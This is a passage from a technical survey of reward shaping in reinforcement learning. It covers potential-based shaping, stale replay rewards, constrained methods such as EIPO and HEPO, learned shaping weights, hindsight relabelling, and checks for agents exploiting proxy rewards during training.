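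Two possible explanations remain, the *critic* and the automatic rescaling of rewards, and neither has been tested. The critic is the network PPO uses to estimate the value of each state. With shaping, it has to learn V − Φ, the original value minus the potential. If it learned this exactly, and the program did not rescale rewards, the shaping would cancel out of every correction and the agent would learn as if there were none. But the potential depends on the agent's position on the whole map, and the critic receives only a small patch of the map. Two identical stretches of wall, one 4 steps from the goal and the other 10, have potentials of −0.33 and −0.83, but the critic has to give both the same value. With two or three failures in ten runs, chance also makes the comparison between the original and shifted potentials uncertain.

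The first candidate would also matter for learned distances, because a potential that uses information the agent lacks, such as a second camera or a record of the whole episode, gives the critic the same difficulty.

### The agent's own estimates as a potential

The ideal potential is the true optimal value, which an agent doesn't have until it has solved the task. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use the agent's current estimate instead:

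Φ(s) = η × max Q(s, a)

where η is a weight and Q the agent's latest estimates. This needs no encoder, map or goal image, and it takes a change of one line in an existing program. The agent earns extra reward for moving into states that it already considers valuable.

Tabular learning provably converges if the weight η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). With γ = 0.99, the upper limit is about 0.005. The experiments on 40 Atari games used weights from 0.5 to 10, all about a hundred times the limit or more, so the proof doesn't cover their results.

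With the best weight for each game, the score improved by more than 10 per cent in 21 games and more than doubled in five. In six games, every weight tried did worse than no shaping. These losses are more telling because the comparison favours the method. The best of six weights, with only five runs each, will often beat a single baseline by luck. Across all the games, a weight of about 2 worked best, raising the median score from 45 to 60 per cent of human level. Performance fell at higher weights.

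The potential and the estimates affect each other. If the agent overrates a state, it earns extra reward for going there. Exact cancellation would remove that reward when the agent leaves, but a network trained on samples cancels it only approximately. Bahrpeyma notes that the analyses of this feedback cover learning with tables, but not cases where the feedback is combined with neural networks and stored experience.

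### Stale rewards in the replay buffer

A potential that changes during training leaves old shaping rewards in the replay buffer. Suppose a step took the agent from a state with a potential of −5 to one with −4, and the encoder has since changed so that the potentials are now −10 and −8. Without discounting, a program could compute three different rewards for this step:

| What the program does | Shaping reward |
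|---|---|
| Keeps the original reward | −4 − (−5) = 1 |
| Recomputes both potentials | −8 − (−10) = 2 |
| Recomputes only the arrival potential | −8 − (−5) = −3 |

The last is a mistake because it mixes two versions of the potential, which breaks Devlin and Kudenko's guarantee for changing potentials. Here it even penalises a correct move.

The other two are both defensible, and Bahrpeyma explains the drawback of each. Keeping the original rewards preserves the cancellation along the episode that produced them, but the algorithm learns from a random batch of steps, which may come from dozens of versions of the potential. Recomputing both potentials makes the whole batch consistent with a single fixed potential, so the original theorem by Ng and colleagues applies at that moment. At the next update the potential changes again, which leaves the best policy the same but changes the values the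 network has to learn. When a state's potential falls from −5 to −10, its correct shaped value rises by 5, and the network has to relearn it even though the underlying task hasn't changed.

Müller and Kudenko justify the recomputed rewards in VLM-PBRS, their vision-language system, with the guarantee for changing potentials. Bahrpeyma objects that their description doesn't make clear whether the program refreshes both potentials. If it does, the system solves a series of tasks with fixed potentials, which differs from the construction in the guarantee's proof. The good results of VLM-PBRS show that recomputing rewards can work, but not which guarantee applies.

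Freezing the potential for long periods reduces the problem, as long as the rest of the algorithm keeps to the same schedule. Many algorithms compute their learning targets from a delayed copy of the value network, which may still reflect the previous potential. Some also add up rewards over several steps, and each sum must use only one version of the potential. PPO discards its data after each update, so it has no stale buffer, but its critic still has to adjust to the changing values.

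### When the task reward is missing or wrong

These problems can delay or prevent learning, but they don't change what counts as success. A more basic limit is that the guarantee only preserves whatever the task reward defines as best.

With no task reward, an exact potential makes every policy equally good, including stepping into the lava or turning on the spot forever. An agent trained only on a learned distance may still behave sensibly with a reward that looks potential-based, but only because the reward departs from the exact form. One common departure is a time limit with no correction for the final potential. After 50 steps with γ = 0.99, the discounted return still includes about 60 per cent of the final potential, so the agent has a reason to be near the goal when time runs out. Another is leaving out γ, which adds a small reward for closeness at every step. In both cases the agent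 optimises the learned distance itself, including its errors.

A medical system shows how much can depend on such a detail. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, use a large language model to write reward functions for treating intensive-care patients, from recorded data. The potential Φ scores how healthy a patient's vital signs and test results look, and the reward for each hour is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) − λ × (cost of the treatment)

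where λ sets how much the cost counts. Xu and colleagues recognise that policy invariance assumes a base reward that already defines ideal behaviour, which in their case would be based on mortality. They deliberately keep the potential form without that base reward, so the health score is part of the objective and no longer just guidance.

Over a stay of T hours, all but the first and last potentials cancel, leaving γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the program set the final potential to 0, as the theorem requires, a policy could influence only the cost, and the best policy would be to give no treatment. The patient's health affects the choice of treatment only if the final potential stays in the sum, where it is weighted by γ^T. With γ = 0.99 and a 72-hour record, that weight would be about one half.

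Xu and colleagues choose between candidate reward functions partly by checking whether the total reward correlates with survival and stable organ function in past records. This is a sensible test of a proxy, but it covers only the treatments that clinicians gave. A new policy might raise the health score in a way that doesn't help patients, much as the autonomous cars raised average speed by blocking the on-ramps.

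A poor task reward causes the same trouble even when the shaping is exact. If blocking the on-ramps is the best policy for average speed, it remains the best policy whatever potential the designer adds, and a well-chosen potential may help the cars find it sooner. Bahrpeyma contrasts potential-based shaping with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a reward model on people's comparisons because nobody can write down the intended reward. The model's output replaces the task reward, and no proof about potentials can show that it matches what people want.

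## Other ways to keep the task reward in control

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged but doesn't ensure that the agent finds it. Other methods use a distance reward that may change which policy is best, then use the task reward to limit the damage. Most of them need a program that can reliably detect success and failure.

### Pushing attempts apart

An agent that minimises its distance to the goal can settle in a local optimum, such as the point on a wall nearest to the goal. In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott and colleagues address this with a method called Sibling Rivalry. The agent makes two attempts from the same start towards the same goal, and each attempt earns less for ending near the place where the other ended. The reward for an attempt that ends in state s_T is

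1, if d(s_T, g) ≤ δ

min( 0, −d(s_T, g) + d(s_T, ḡ) ), otherwise

Here g is the goal, δ is the distance that counts as success, and ḡ is the state in which the other attempt ended.

Suppose both attempts end at the same point on a wall, 3 metres from the goal, so each earns −3. If one of them instead backs away and ends 5 metres from the goal and 4 metres from where the other ended, it earns −1 rather than the −5 that a plain distance reward would give. The agent then has a reason to leave the wall. But the attempt that stayed at the wall now earns 0, the most a failure can earn. Sibling Rivalry therefore excludes the attempt closer to the goal from training unless it reached the goal or the two attempts ended within a set distance ε of each other.

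As the agent improves, ḡ usually lies close to g. The two distances then nearly cancel, so a failed attempt earns about 0 and the reward reverts to the sparse task reward without needing a schedule.

Trott and colleagues tested this in a 2D maze and in a maze for a simulated four-legged robot. Agents with Sibling Rivalry found the goal in all five runs in each maze, and agents with the plain distance reward never did. In another test, the agent had to copy a picture by switching pixels on and off in a 13-by-13 grid. Early random switching mostly made the picture worse, so agents with the plain distance reward learned not to switch pixels at all. Sibling Rivalry prevented this.

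The method needs complete episodes and control over the start and the goal, which is harder to arrange with a physical robot than in a simulator. It also needs a suitable ε, and success depended strongly on that setting in the longest U-shaped mazes, where almost every position on the route is further from the goal than the dead end is. A learned distance would add another risk, because d is also used to determine success. If d placed a misleading view within δ of the goal, an attempt that ended at that view would earn the full reward of 1, wherever the other attempt ended.

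### Requiring a minimum task return

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, keep the extra reward but require the agent to earn as much task reward as the best policy would without it. Nobody knows that best return in advance, so their method, EIPO, trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses it as a reference. The main policy trains on

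(1 + μ) × task reward + extra reward

where μ is a number that the program adjusts during training:

μ ← μ − step size × [ J(main policy) − J(reference policy) ]

J is the expected task return, and μ cannot fall below 0. Suppose success is worth 1, and the main policy succeeds in 30 per cent of episodes while the reference succeeds in 50 per cent. Ignoring discounting, a step size of 0.5 then raises μ by 0.1, which gives the task reward more weight. When the main policy earns a higher return than the reference, μ falls and the extra reward gains influence. To reduce the data it needs, EIPO collects episodes with one policy at a time and reweights them to train the other, which assumes that the two policies behave similarly.

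Chen and colleagues tested EIPO with exploration bonuses, not distance rewards. Across 61 Atari games, an agent trained with EIPO had a 65 per cent chance of outscoring one trained on the task reward alone. An agent trained with the same bonus at a constant weight had a 49 per cent chance. In preliminary tests with a different exploration bonus and the same EIPO settings, the gains were less consistent.

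*Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) adapts the idea to hand-designed rewards. On hard robot tasks, a policy trained on the task reward alone often learns so little that matching it is easy, so the paper's method, HEPO, uses a reference policy trained only on the designer's reward. The main policy must earn at least as much task reward as the reference. On 29 simulated robot tasks, HEPO had a 62 per cent chance of doing better than training on the designer's reward alone. EIPO did better than training on the task reward alone, but not better than training on the designer's reward.

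The benchmark designers had tuned those rewards heavily. For a harder test, Lee and colleagues gave twelve graduate students a short time to write rewards for a robot arm that had to open a cabinet. Two of the twelve rewards had the wrong sign on the distance term, so they rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. In the results below, 0 is the return of a random policy and 1 is the return of a policy trained on the benchmark's own reward. Each figure is the average over the middle half of the runs.

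| How the agent used the students' rewards | Task return |
|---|---|
| Trained on them alone | 0.44 |
| HEPO | 0.94 |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.00 |
| HuRL, which changes their weight during training | 0.00 |

HEPO did significantly better than training on the student's reward alone for nine of the twelve rewards. In one of the other rewards, the penalty on the arm's actions had a weight of 1 instead of the benchmark's 7.5. Training on that reward alone gave a return below 1, while HEPO's return was close to or above 1, which suggests that HEPO works better with badly scaled terms.

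Lee and colleagues conclude from their results that policy invariance rarely holds in practice. That goes too far, because the theorem does not guarantee that agents will find the best policy. They also used the designer's reward for each step as the potential, which isn't necessarily a good estimate of a state's value. Where that reward includes a penalty on actions, the potential depends on the action as well as the state, and the original guarantee applies only with a correction.

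A constraint of this kind is weak when its reference policy earns little task reward. On Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid, a policy trained on the approach-only bonus alone would shuttle between two cells and earn no task reward. Every policy would then satisfy HEPO's constraint, including one that shuttles. EIPO's constraint would exclude shuttling only after its own reference policy had learned to reach the goal. HEPO also has no proof that it converges to the best policy.

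### Learning the shaping weight

Instead of choosing α by hand, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, train a network to set it. The network gives each state and action its own weight z, and the agent trains on

task reward + z(s, a) × F

The program alternates between improving the policy on this combined reward and adjusting the weights. To adjust them, it estimates how different weights would have changed the policy's improvement, then shifts them in the direction that raises the task return. If a larger weight in some state would have made the agent turn left more often, and turning left leads to more task reward, that weight goes up. A weight can also become negative, which turns a penalty into a reward.

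Hu and colleagues tested three versions on the pole-balancing task, where the agent gets a task reward of −1 if the pole falls. When the shaping reward encouraged the correct push, the average weight on that reward rose from 1 to 1.5 in one version and 1.8 in another. When the shaping reward penalised the correct push, agents that simply added it to the task reward did poorly throughout. Two of the three versions learned negative weights and kept the pole up for about 180 of 200 steps, close to the result without any shaping.

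In those tests the shaping reward was right everywhere or wrong everywhere, and a single learned weight for all states worked faster than separate ones. The separate weights did better when the reward was right for a pole leaning one way and wrong for a pole leaning the other. A learned distance is usually wrong only in some places, as in the second case.

*Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (2021) objects that this method needs a useful shaping reward to begin with. The pole-balancing results suggest that this isn't always true, but balancing is an easy case because an untrained agent soon drops the pole and learns something from the fall. In a maze where every attempt fails, no small change in the weights changes the task return, so the program has no basis for adjusting them and the agent follows the initial weights. Even with enough feedback, changing the reward too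 quickly could destabilise learning, and Bahrpeyma lists how the speed of these changes affects stability as an unresolved question.

### Learning a reward from rankings

A program can also learn a dense reward from the task reward itself, without a distance. *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Memarian, Goo and colleagues, 2021) ranks the agent's attempts by task return and trains a network to reproduce the ranking. The network learns from pairs of attempts with the same formula as VLM-PBRS, but the formula uses each attempt's total reward instead of each image's score.

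The agent trains on the network's reward alone. Its new attempts are ranked by task return and added to the network's training data. If the agent finds behaviour that the network rewards too highly, attempts that use it rank low, and the network can learn to lower their reward.

Memarian and colleagues prove that two rewards have the same best policies if they rank all possible attempts in the same order and the environment is deterministic. Determinism is necessary because a ranking doesn't capture the size of the differences. Suppose a safe route always returns 0.5, while a risky one returns 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. The safe route has the higher average return, 0.5 compared with 0.4. If the learned reward lowers the safe route's return to 0.1 and leaves the other two returns unchanged, the three outcomes keep their order, but the risky route now has the higher average, 0.4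 compared with 0.1.

The theorem also helps little when the task reward is given only for success. All failed attempts then get the same task reward, so a learned reward that ranks attempts as the task reward does must give them all the same total and cannot favour those that get closer to the goal.

The experiments avoided this difficulty because the agent received its accumulated reward every 20 steps, so attempts differed in return from the start. On all six simulated walking and swimming tasks, agents with the learned reward learned faster than agents with the delayed reward. On five, they did about as well as agents with the original dense reward, or better. Memarian and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments did not strictly meet the theorem's assumptions.

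They considered using the learned reward as a potential, which would have kept the original guarantee. They decided against it because the influence of potential-based shaping can disappear as the agent learns.

### Fading the shaping out

A simpler precaution is to lower α to 0 during training, so that the agent ends up learning from the task reward alone. This removes the incentive to exploit the distance, but the agent has to be succeeding at the task before α reaches 0.

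In the earlier example, an agent shuttles between two cells to collect the approach-only bonus. Once the bonus falls below about 0.73 of its full strength, going straight to the goal earns more than shuttling until time runs out. But an agent that has never reached the goal has never received the reward for doing so, so it may keep shuttling until the bonus disappears and only the original sparse reward remains.

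*AtomicRL* and *LaGEA* both lower the weight of their dense rewards, but Chen and colleagues tested fading more directly. Across the Atari games, an exploration bonus that shrank on a fixed schedule did better than a constant one. EIPO had a 59 per cent chance of beating the shrinking bonus. EIPO also reduced the bonus's influence over time in most games, but in some, such as *Carnival*, it raised that influence late in training, and the score then jumped. A fixed schedule would have removed the bonus while it was still useful.

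### Rewarding only a small distance

The designer can also reward the agent only when the distance falls below a threshold. In tasks that involve moving an object, *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) gives a reward of −1 while the object is more than ε from its goal and 0 once it is within ε. All distances above the threshold earn the same reward, so errors among them no longer matter, and the agent can't collect reward by repeatedly approaching and retreating outside the threshold.

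Errors near the threshold still matter. Xie and colleagues' robot earned reward only when a classifier's confidence was above a threshold, and it still exploited the classifier. ε also has no natural unit in a latent space, so it needs checking against examples of success and near misses. For some tasks, no ε is right. Davchev and colleagues point out that a plug can be within ε of its target position and still not be in the socket, so they take the reward for the real task from the environment and use the latent threshold only for substitute goals.

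### Learning from goals the agent did reach

A threshold makes rewards sparse again, because an untrained agent seldom gets within ε of the goal. Hindsight experience replay, the relabelling method used in RIG, lets the agent learn from these failures. *Competitive Experience Replay* (2019) describes the method as storing each episode twice, once with the original goal and once with a substitute. If an agent on the grid aims for (7,7) but ends at (4,5), the second copy has (4,5) as its goal, and the step that reached it counts as a success.

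The policy takes the goal as an input, so what it learns about reaching (4,5) can help it reach (7,7). The reward for arriving at a substitute goal is correct even with a poor encoder, because the encoder compares an observation with itself. But the encoder can wrongly place other states within ε of that goal.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* also tests several shaped rewards in place of the threshold reward. Neither the base learning algorithm nor the version with relabelling solved any of the tasks with them. The paper suggests that this is because a shaped reward can differ greatly from the success condition, which concerns only where the object ends up, and because it penalises clumsy behaviour. The pixel grid in *Keeping Your Distance* shows how such a penalty can stop an agent from practising the skill it needs. The result doesn't rule out combining relabelling with shaped rewards, since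 RIG successfully used relabelling with a dense latent distance.

Relabelling works best when learning to reach nearby goals helps the agent reach distant ones. With relabelling, the agent found the goal in only one of five runs in the 2D maze but learned quickly on the pixel grid. Davchev and colleagues explain that on long tasks an agent can learn to reach states near its starting point without ever completing the task, so they take substitute goals from demonstrations.

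*ARCHER* (2018) argues that relabelling also makes replayed outcomes look more likely than they were. For example, suppose an action moves the agent to one of ten cells at random. The agent reaches any particular cell a tenth of the time, but if the program always relabels the goal as the cell the agent reached, every relabelled copy shows a success. *ARCHER* reports better results when relabelled experience earns a larger reward than real experience, but the agent still needs real attempts at the original goal.

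### Detecting trouble during training

Whichever method a designer uses, the training log should record the task return and the shaping return separately. A gap between them can indicate a problem, but the designer usually has to watch episodes to find the cause. The most useful episodes to watch are those where the two returns disagree. Failures with a high shaping return can reveal a loop, a place where the agent waits, or a state that the encoder confuses with the goal, while successes with a low shaping return show where the distance penalises correct moves. Random sampling can miss these cases. If 5 per cent of episodes contain an exploit, a random sample of 40 has about a 13 per cent chance of including none of them.

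Some of the methods also produce warning signs. Hu and colleagues suggest using the learned weights to judge the quality of a shaping reward, so negative weights in a region would be a reason to check the encoder there. In EIPO and HEPO, a steadily rising μ means the main policy keeps earning less task reward than its reference.

These checks need a measure of success that is independent of the distance. If one model supplies both, the constrained and weight-learning methods can steer the agent towards states that the model wrongly counts as successes. Where no sensor can detect success, a person can judge a sample of final states or measure them by hand, as Nair and colleagues did with the puck.
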